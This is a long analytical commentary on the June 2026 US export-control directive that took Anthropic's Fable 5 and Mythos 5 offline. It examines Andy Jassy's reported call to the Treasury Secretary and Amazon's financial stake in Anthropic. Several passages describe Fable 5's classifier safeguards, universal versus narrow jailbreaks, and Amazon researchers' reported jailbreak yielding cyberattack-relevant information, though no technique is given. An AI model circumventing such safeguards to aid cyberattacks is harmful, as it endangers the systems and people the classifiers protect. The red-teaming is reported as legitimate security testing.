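# Commentary on why Andy Jassy raised Anthropic's Mythos-class models with the Trump administration

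## The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the United States government barred foreign nationals from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, took both offline for everyone that evening. The order came a day after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told a cabinet member that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and had invested at least $13 billion since 2023, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

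Three other people were involved. Dario Amodei cofounded Anthropic and is its chief executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the cabinet member who spoke to Jassy. He was already leading the administration's response to Anthropic's most capable models, largely because attacks using them could threaten the financial system. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order because his department oversees export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad.

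The shutdown came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public.

### The two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, appeared in April 2026. It could find previously unknown flaws in software, including code that specialists had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks on its own. Anthropic considered this too dangerous for general release, so it offered the preview only through Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Amazon and Microsoft were among the twelve launch partners, and about 40 more American software companies joined later.

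On 9 June Anthropic released both successors. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to the general public with the safeguards in place. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from giving a handful of organisations access to selling a public version in less than three months.

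The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 on a dangerous subject such as hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic wrote at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests too, because it considered inconveniencing a few programmers better than letting an attack through.

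A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is "universal" if it works across a wide range of forbidden tasks and "narrow" if it does not. A narrow jailbreak may only unlock a harmless task that cautious classifiers block, while a universal one unlocks most of what the safeguards exist to prevent. Before the launch, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack Fable 5's classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic acknowledged that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks altogether. It was therefore no surprise that somebody found a jailbreak of some kind.

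### From release to shutdown

Within two days of the release, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak and written up what they got Fable 5 to do. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy also raised the finding with White House officials and then with Bessent.

On the Friday, government officials told Anthropic either to fix the jailbreak or to take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. In the calls with the White House that followed, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could produce the same results, but the officials did not accept this.

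The directive, a letter from Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days.

Accounts differ on whether the government wanted the full shutdown. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) presents it as the "net effect" of an order about foreign nationals and describes the affair as a misunderstanding. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, which relies largely on a US official, reports that Lutnick called Amodei at President Trump's direction to warn him of the letter. After it arrived, Amodei realised that Anthropic would have to take the models down completely and called back, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. An official has some reason to present an unplanned outcome as intended, but the Axios account fits the government's demand only hours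 earlier that Anthropic fix the models or withdraw them, which did not mention nationality.

### Why an order about foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. This allows the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls at the Commerce Department, to notify a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic immediately needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

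Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users abroad, because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Giving a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa access to the model would count much as if Anthropic had shipped it to Canada. The rule also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, foreigners under the rule include everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as entities incorporated outside the country.

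Anthropic therefore could not rely on a user's location and would have had to establish each user's legal status. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to do this in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Many people also reach a model indirectly, through software that another company has built on it. Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that an internal tool or automated agent could unintentionally pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. Each such request risked penalties, so the only sure way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

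It is unclear whether the government had the power to do this. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the directive was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training), and the first time it had treated remote access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

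The Harvard essay raises a similar doubt, based on the text of the rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce would most likely reply that a rival could put a huge number of questions to the model and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. The essay disputes this because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering questions one.

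The directive was also broader than one of the two provisions Lutnick cited. That provision concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, while the directive covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown grants that the worry about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking ability, but it finds the step from that worry to a worldwide rule unprecedented.

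Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute, and it did not think the directive followed such a process.

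### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, thought the first round of changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic says the final version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

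Mythos 5 returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter from Lutnick, sent on 26 June, which cited "significant progress" and dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but the government had approved the organisations using it by name. Fable 5 had been on sale to anybody, so its safety depended on its safeguards holding.

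Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, on 30 June. Access returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to report significant jailbreaks to it quickly. It also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

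### The Pentagon dispute and the question about Amazon

Anthropic was on poor terms with the administration well before June. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label, which no American business had received before, barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and Anthropic went to court.

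The courts ruled after the shutdown and reached different results. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and struck down the designation before her, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, which rested on a different statute, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider. In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case.

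Given that history, some observers saw the directive as further punishment, Fortune (2026) noted the day after the shutdown. But relations had seemed to improve in April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on the release of Mythos Preview. Even if old hostility explains why the government responded so harshly, it does not explain why the complaint came from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and had no part in the Pentagon's quarrel. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched".

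On 16 June, Fortune (2026) asked, "Why would a company tattle on a product it owns a slice of?" The technology site Gizmodo asked a similar question in its headline, *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?*, and suggested three possible answers underneath: "Petty, vindictive, or pragmatic?"

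## What was reported about Jassy's call

The news reports agree that on Thursday 11 June Jassy warned senior officials about security risks in Anthropic's new models. Most of them name Bessent or trace the warning to tests by Amazon researchers. They disagree on whether Amazon approached the government, answered a request from it, or raised the matter in a conversation about something else. Gizmodo's headline described Jassy as "tattling", which implies that he went to the government with a complaint. Almost everything published about the call came from anonymous sources.

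### The first reports

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the story on Saturday 13 June. Two sources "familiar with the conversations" told it that Jassy was one of the tech leaders who had raised concerns with senior officials that week, and that his calls with officials in the previous few days had helped set the export restrictions in motion. It is unclear from that description whether the sources took part in the conversations or only heard about them, and whether they worked for Amazon, the government or somebody else.

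According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy told Bessent and others that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful in cyberattacks. This tied a general security concern to a specific test. It also made Jassy's role look larger as other outlets repeated the story. The Information's sources had said his calls helped bring about the restrictions. By the end of the day, The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown that shut down Anthropic’s most* (2026) described him in its headline as having reportedly triggered them.

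Reuters had one source, a "person familiar with the matter". Its story, which Arab News ran in the Gulf and Pakistan as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown, source* (2026), describes Jassy's role in nearly the same words as The Information. Reuters may well have spoken to one of the same people, so its report adds less confirmation than a second outlet normally would. Reuters also states explicitly that Amazon would not confirm even that it had spoken to the government about Anthropic's models.

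Politico has the best sourcing for the bare fact that Jassy gave a warning. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, attribute it to two administration officials and a senior White House official, so the reader at least knows where the three sources worked. They report that by Friday morning the issue had reached a meeting of Bessent, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles. A White House official also told them that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof", which would mean the government did not act on Jassy's word alone.

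David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave an on-the-record account on X that weekend. The Miami Herald quoted him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had been testing Fable and "came forward" with a jailbreak. Sacks did not name Amazon or Jassy, though his description of the partner fits Amazon.

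Together these reports make it very likely that Jassy gave the warning. They are much weaker on how he came to give it.

### An urgent report or a passing remark

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, also from 13 June, reports that Amazon initiated the contact. "Sources familiar" told Axios that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report on how it had jailbroken the model. Axios calls the report urgent and describes a scramble inside the White House after it arrived. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Axios attributes the shutdown to all these calls together.

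If the five other companies had no stake in Anthropic and raised the same alarm within a few hours, Amazon's relationship with Anthropic would be a weaker explanation for Jassy's call. But Axios did not name the companies or report what they told the government, so they may have been repeating Amazon's finding or complaining about something else. Axios reported five companies besides Amazon, while GeekWire, citing Axios, counted Amazon among the five.

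Fortune published a different account on 18 June. Herrera and Nolan write that the crackdown began "almost by accident". Two sources familiar with Amazon told them that Jassy brought up the vulnerability during a previously scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated topic. The officials encouraged him to take it directly to Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Jassy could have mentioned the finding on the scheduled call, called Bessent at the officials' suggestion, and had Amazon send its written report that evening. That would also explain why The Information's sources mentioned more than one call. Axios' *They screwed us*, from 15 June, reports that Jassy called Bessent, which fits both Fortune's version and Axios' earlier one.

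Cai and Haslett also report, in parentheses, that Amazon "was responding to an administration request for feedback", according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. If the government had already asked Amazon about the new model, Jassy was answering a question, but in Fortune's account he raised the subject himself, on a call about something else. The person may have meant only that White House officials had asked Jassy to speak to Bessent. Or the administration may have been asking large companies for their opinion of Fable since its release, which would also explain the five other callers, although Axios doesn't report any such requests.

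Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote on 14 June that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable at the White House's request or on its own initiative. The longer Fortune article four days later describes Amazon's researchers as "busy stress-testing" the model and does not mention a request. Amazon had its own reasons to run such tests because it offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers, so the testing alone does not suggest that it was looking for something to report.

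A call scheduled for another purpose shows that Jassy did not arrange the conversation to report Anthropic, but he could still have decided beforehand to mention the jailbreak. Even in the account most favorable to him, he chose to raise the matter with the White House and then to repeat it to the cabinet member in charge of the response to Anthropic's models. An explanation of his motive has to cover both choices, but not a request for a shutdown, because Axios, Politico and Fortune do not report that he asked the government to do anything in particular.

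### What Amazon told Anthropic, and what Jassy told Bessent

Two further details in Herrera and Nolan's article would make the call look less hostile, and they give no source for either.

Amazon reportedly "promptly notified Anthropic" of the jailbreak, apparently before Jassy spoke to anyone in government. Security researchers normally tell the developer first so that it has a chance to fix the problem. Some indirect evidence supports this account. A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government gave the company no details of the supposed threat when it demanded the shutdown on Friday, yet in that day's calls Anthropic's officials already knew enough about Amazon's jailbreak to dispute its seriousness. They probably learned about it from Amazon, although government officials could also have described it during the calls. It is unclear how long Anthropic had known, but Fable 5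 was so new that the company can have had very little time to respond.

The other detail is that Jassy stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models, not only Anthropic's. If he did, it is harder to argue that he acted purely out of a grudge against Anthropic, because he was inviting scrutiny of its competitors as well. But no other outlet's account of the conversation includes this. The Information and Reuters describe concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models, and Axios' article of 15 June describes a fear that Mythos and Fable in particular could be jailbroken. Those outlets may have left out the broader point because only Anthropic's models were in the news. The government did not take it up. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they were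 less capable than Mythos.

### What the sources had to gain

The administration's sources had a strong reason to emphasise Amazon's role. Axios reported that officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A warning from one of Anthropic's own investors was a much better justification than the Pentagon dispute, and Sacks used it that way, stressing the partner's credibility and, as Nolan reports, rejecting any connection with that dispute. An urgent report backed by calls from other companies further helps the government's case by making drastic action look like the only responsible course.

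The same officials were angry with Anthropic. One told Axios that the company had "screwed us". Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and claimed that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem. Two of Politico's sources said there was a delay in reaching Amodei on the Friday because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic's spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said Amodei was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request. The dispute is minor, but it suggests some caution about details from unnamed officials that embarrass Anthropic. The officials' agreement that Jassy raised concerns on the Thursday is more trustworthy, since people familiar with Amazon say the same.

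The government may also have had reasons for the directive that did not come from Jassy. Semafor reported, again from unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak that Amazon found. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the severity of the response is a poor guide to what Jassy told Bessent.

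People close to Amazon had the opposite interest. By the time Fortune's longer article appeared, Amazon had been seen for five days as the company that informed on its own partner. A scheduled call, an unrelated topic, a suggestion from the White House, a prior warning to Anthropic and a general worry about all laboratories each make Jassy look less like an informer. The account could still be true, since the people who know how a private call came about are mostly those who were on it or who work for them, and White House officials could easily have contradicted the detail about the scheduling. But the anonymous versions from Amazon's side changed. In Saturday's version, the company was responding to a request, while in the following Thursday's, its chief executive happened to mention the problem. Different people may have been speaking, each with part of the story. In neither version did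 Amazon set out to report Anthropic.

Anthropic's side said little about Jassy, and its sources criticized the government instead. Anthropic depends on Amazon for money and computing, so it has good reason not to attack Amazon's chief executive in the press. Its restraint is therefore not evidence that it thought the call was reasonable.

### Amazon's statement and the months since

Amazon gave the same statement to The Information, Axios, Reuters, Fortune and GeekWire. It wrote that, as a large cloud provider with public and private customers, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share the details of such discussions.

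The statement does not mention Jassy, Bessent, Anthropic or Fable, and it does not confirm or deny that a call took place. The phrase "seek our counsel" favours the account from Politico's source, in which the administration approached Amazon first. But the sentence describes what governments commonly do, and would be accurate even if nobody in the administration had asked Amazon about Fable. Amazon was still using the statement on 18 June, several days after major newspapers began naming its chief executive as the source of the warning. A company would usually deny such a story if it were invented, so the absence of a denial is modest evidence that the call took place, though not evidence for any particular account of it.

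Herrera and Nolan write that after raising the alarm, Amazon took "a step back" from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government. This could mean that Jassy only wanted to pass on a finding. It could equally mean that the reaction embarrassed the company, or that nobody needed its help once the Commerce Department took over.

Nobody asked about the affair on Amazon's quarterly earnings call on 30 July, according to StatementDog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Analysts from six firms asked about profit margins, data centres, chips and groceries. Jassy named Anthropic as a major customer for Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, but did not mention Fable, the directive or his conversation with Bessent.

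Jassy came closest to the subject when he introduced AWS Continuum, a new service that uses frontier models to find and fix weaknesses in a company's code. He told investors that such models were making it easier to find flaws that people had missed, which was "obviously concerning" for companies that protect important data. This is consistent with the general worry that, according to Fortune, he expressed to Bessent. Later in the call, though, he spoke of "all the noise and the hype" about the security risk from the most powerful models. He may have meant that the risk was exaggerated, or only that customers kept bringing it up. Both remarks helped promote a product, so they reveal little about what he believed on 11 June.

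The next earnings call, on 29 October, made news for other reasons. In *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, Millward (2026) reported that Jassy predicted Bedrock could become as large as Amazon's main cloud computing service. Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers use models from many developers.

As of early December 2026, Jassy does not appear to have explained the call in public, and Amazon does not appear to have added to its June statement. Amodei seems to have been just as quiet about Jassy's role. At the G7 summit in France on 17 June, while his models were still offline, he reportedly urged political and business leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" in how they regulate AI.

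## Why the call looked contrary to Amazon's interest

The question that Fortune and Gizmodo asked rests on four premises:

1. Harm to Anthropic costs Amazon money.
2. Jassy could expect the call to harm Anthropic.
3. Nothing that Amazon gained or avoided elsewhere outweighed that cost.
4. Jassy acted in Amazon's interest.

If all four were true, Jassy would not have made the call. He very probably did, so at least one must be false. Explaining his motive largely means choosing which one to reject.

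If Jassy called out of spite, he wanted to hurt Anthropic even if it hurt Amazon too. A much kinder explanation also drops the assumption that he was acting in Amazon's interest. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, describes a "benefit-of-the-doubt view" on which Amazon was genuinely unnerved by Fable 5 and wanted the government to know. Someone alarmed enough might report a danger even if doing so hurt his company.

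In other explanations, Jassy was looking after Amazon, but the company had more at stake than its investment in Anthropic. He may have wanted a stronger position in bargaining with Anthropic, which had also signed large computing deals with Google and SpaceX. He may have wanted to slow down a competitor, since Amazon sells other companies' models and has invested in OpenAI. Or he may have worried that keeping quiet about a known danger could cause Amazon legal trouble or lose it government customers. In each case, Amazon had an interest that outweighed the cost to its investment. Another possibility is that Jassy miscalculated, expecting officials to ask for a fix and not foreseeing serious harm to Anthropic.

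These explanations can be combined, and how plausible each one is depends on how much the call could cost Amazon. A little irritation or a small commercial advantage would be enough to explain the call if the cost was trivial, but if it ran to many billions of dollars, Jassy either had a strong reason or made a serious mistake.

Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Roytburg that a setback for the leading developer of frontier models would not hurt Amazon much, because Amazon is losing the race to build them. That may be true of Amazon as a model developer, but Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, and its accounts show how much it could lose in each role.

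### How much Amazon had invested

Published figures for Amazon's investment range from $8 billion to $33 billion, mainly because they have different cutoff dates and some include money that Amazon has only promised. Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and the end of 2025 by buying convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In April 2026 it bought $5 billion of preferred stock, bringing the total to the $13 billion that Herrera and Nolan reported. It put another $5 billion into the Series H funding round in May 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites Amazon's quarterly filing for all three amounts, which total $18 billion as of 30 June.

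When Amazon announced the April deal, it offered to invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain commercial milestones. The last $5 billion, Amazon's Series H purchase, came out of that amount and left $15 billion, so Amazon could eventually have invested $33 billion.

The Anthropic stock that Amazon bought in April had more than doubled in value within weeks. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, when other investors were offering to buy in at more than $800 billion.

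Amazon's preferred stock in Anthropic is non-voting, and its ownership is capped at 12%, according to the contracts Anthropic published with its share prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon still holds notes with a face value of $6.2 billion because converting them into shares would have taken it over the cap.

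Being a lender gives Amazon little protection if Anthropic's business goes badly. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $97.9 billion at the end of June because they could convert into shares. If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon would have a claim to only the $6.2 billion it had lent.

### What the holding was worth

*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $74.2 billion at the end of March. That figure was based on Anthropic's February funding round, which valued the company at $380 billion. The May round valued it at $965 billion. By 30 June, according to INDmoney, Amazon's holding stood at $190.4 billion, more than ten times what Amazon had paid.

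| Date (2026) | Preferred stock | Convertible notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $74.2 billion |
| 30 June | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion | $190.4 billion |
| 30 September | $92.5 billion | $146.2 billion | $238.7 billion |

The June total is nearly 20% of $965 billion. INDmoney cautions that this is an estimate of Amazon's economic interest, not a confirmed ownership percentage, because about half of the holding is still debt.

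The increase had a large effect on Amazon's profits. A few days after the shutdown, Roytburg wrote that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from Anthropic. This is slightly too high. Amazon (2026) reported a first-quarter gain of $16.8 billion from Anthropic, which is more than half of its net income of $30.3 billion, but the gain is before tax and net income is after tax. The gain was about 42% of pre-tax profit. The share was larger in the second quarter, for which Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income, "primarily from our investments in Anthropic". That was about two-thirds of its pre-tax profit of $80.9 billion.

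Even this figure covers only about half of Amazon's paper gain. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes Amazon's filing, which attributes $50.5 billion of the quarter's gain to its preferred stock, marked up to match the prices in Anthropic's funding rounds. Amazon records gains on the notes under "other comprehensive income" instead of net income. Its second-quarter accounts show a pre-tax gain of about $55.7 billion on debt securities under that heading. The two gains and the $10 billion of new stock account for the whole rise from $74.2 billion to $190.4 billion.

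Amazon's second-quarter gain came from the May funding price, so it doesn't show whether the shutdown harmed Amazon, even though Fable 5 was still offline when the quarter ended. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explained that Amazon values its preferred stock at the last observed purchase price and changes that value only when a new price appears. No new price appeared between the shutdown and 30 June, so the preferred stock would have had the same value in Amazon's accounts if Fable 5 had never gone offline.

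Amazon estimates the fair value of the notes every quarter, so the shutdown could in principle have affected their valuation. The per-share figures that Cape Fear Advisors gave for September imply that Amazon valued the notes at roughly $53 a share at the end of June. Investors in the May round had paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later share split. The shutdown might explain part of that gap, but so might a discount because Amazon could not easily sell the notes.

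Anthropic's own accounts show the same revaluation as a loss. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explained that the loss appeared because the stock had gone up. Amazon holds all the notes still outstanding. Both companies' entries record a rise in Anthropic's value, and a fall would hurt Amazon, although the accounts can make it look as though Amazon gains when Anthropic loses.

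### What a 10% fall would have cost

If the shutdown had lowered Anthropic's value by 10%, from $965 billion to just under $870 billion, Amazon's holding at 30 June would have lost about $19.0 billion before tax. That loss would have been larger than the $16.6 billion operating income of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in the second quarter, and slightly larger than the $18 billion Amazon had invested in Anthropic since 2023.

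The $19.0 billion loss looks much smaller beside Amazon as a whole. Boardroom Alpha's page on Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the company's market value as $2.9 trillion, so the loss is about two-thirds of 1% of it. Amazon had 10.8 billion shares outstanding, so the loss comes to about $1.77 on a share worth roughly $270. Large companies' share prices often move by more than that in a day for no obvious reason. Even if Anthropic had become worthless, Amazon would have lost less than 7% of its market value.

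Gizmodo's phrase "a drop in the bucket" is therefore a fair description of what Amazon could afford. It also suggests that Jassy was under little personal pressure to avoid the loss, because shareholders would hardly have noticed it in the share price. But the call is still puzzling even if Amazon could afford to lose $19 billion. A chief executive acting in his company's interest would risk that much only if he expected something worth more in return or thought the loss unlikely.

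The loss would also have been on paper. Amazon would not have had to pay anyone if the price fell, and it had no easy way to sell its holding at the May price because Anthropic was a private company. The part of the loss on the notes would not have reduced Amazon's net income. The values are also imprecise. At the end of September, Amazon valued its notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, a difference of $15.7 billion that is nearly as large as the loss in the example.

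Amazon would have recovered a little through the $15 billion it could still invest. If that money bought shares at their price at the time of investment, a 10% fall would have given Amazon about $1.7 billion more stock for the same money. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out several of the conversion prices, so it is unclear whether the contract works this way. Even if it does, $1.7 billion is less than a tenth of the loss on the shares and notes Amazon already held.

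The 10% is only an illustration, and each percentage point fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $1.9 billion. On 11 June, Jassy should have considered the size of a possible fall multiplied by its probability. If he thought there was a one in ten chance that his call would reduce Anthropic's value by 10%, the expected cost to Amazon was about $1.9 billion. If he thought a shutdown was almost certain, it was many times that. The accounts show that Amazon had a great deal to lose, but the expected cost of the call depends on what Jassy thought the government would do.

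### Whether AWS was paid regardless

Anthropic also pays Amazon for computing. In the April deal, it committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity. If AWS gets this money whether or not Anthropic's models are running, a shutdown might seem to cost Amazon's cloud business nothing.

Anthropic's share prospectus, first published in October 2026, largely supports the claim about payment. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported from an amended version that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 and pay any shortfall. Zinner quotes the prospectus as requiring the minimum "regardless of actual usage", and adds that Anthropic can leave the contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. The terms allow certain adjustments and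 exceptions, which might or might not cover a government ban. The contract was already running when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

The shutdown did not leave Amazon's computers idle either. Anthropic wrote in April that it was using over one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude. The older Claude models stayed online, and the directive did not stop Anthropic from training new ones.

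Zinner points out that a right to payment is only worth something if the customer can pay. Three weeks without Fable 5 was unlikely to threaten Anthropic's ability to pay. By 30 September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, against $69.8 billion of commitments due over the following year. A permanent ban on its best models would have been a greater threat, because Anthropic would still have owed the money but would have had a much smaller business to pay it from. Amazon's minimum runs for ten years, and Sean calculates that it alone equals about 19% of AWS's backlog, the work that customers have ordered but AWS has not yet delivered.

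The guarantee also covers only Anthropic's minimum spending, and a fast-growing customer may spend far more. Anthropic could take that extra business to other suppliers. By the autumn it had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure from all its suppliers, and Amazon's minimum was about 12% of that total. If the call made Anthropic trust Amazon less, AWS could lose future orders without Anthropic breaking its existing contract.

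AWS also resells Claude and earns money from that only when its customers use the models. More than 100,000 of them did so through Bedrock. EconoTimes reports that the cloud companies' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion across the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. The immediate loss from the shutdown was probably small, since Fable 5 was new and customers could go back to an older model.

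AWS was mostly protected from a short shutdown, but Amazon's investment in Anthropic was not, and Amazon had more at stake there than in the guaranteed payments. Spread evenly, the guaranteed minimum is worth $11 billion a year. If AWS earns its usual operating margin of about 39% on that, which is uncertain for AI computing, its profit is about $4.3 billion a year. The 10% fall in the value of Amazon's holding would cancel out more than four years of that profit.

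### The pending flotation

The call came at a sensitive time for Amazon's investment. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Nolan then wrote that Anthropic was widely expected to seek a valuation of $1 trillion or more. Jassy spoke to Bessent ten days after the announcement.

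A flotation would eventually let Amazon sell some of its holding, and the offer price would replace the May funding round as the measure of what its preferred stock was worth. A bad offering, or a long delay, would therefore have cost Amazon more than a few weeks of lost sales at Anthropic. Roytburg wrote on 16 June that investors now had to ask whether Anthropic's valuation allowed for a government willing to switch off its flagship product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told her that the fight with the government would hurt Anthropic's future valuation and share price. He also expected the two sides to make up within 48 hours, but it took two weeks.

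Anthropic's IPO went well. The company published its prospectus on 26 October and later set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that it sold 980 million shares at $83 on 19 November. The shares closed 17% higher that day, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. They fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune.

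The offer price was about 41% higher than what investors had paid in May. At $83 a share, the preferred stock Amazon held and the shares its notes could convert into were together worth close to $290 billion, about $100 billion more than in June.

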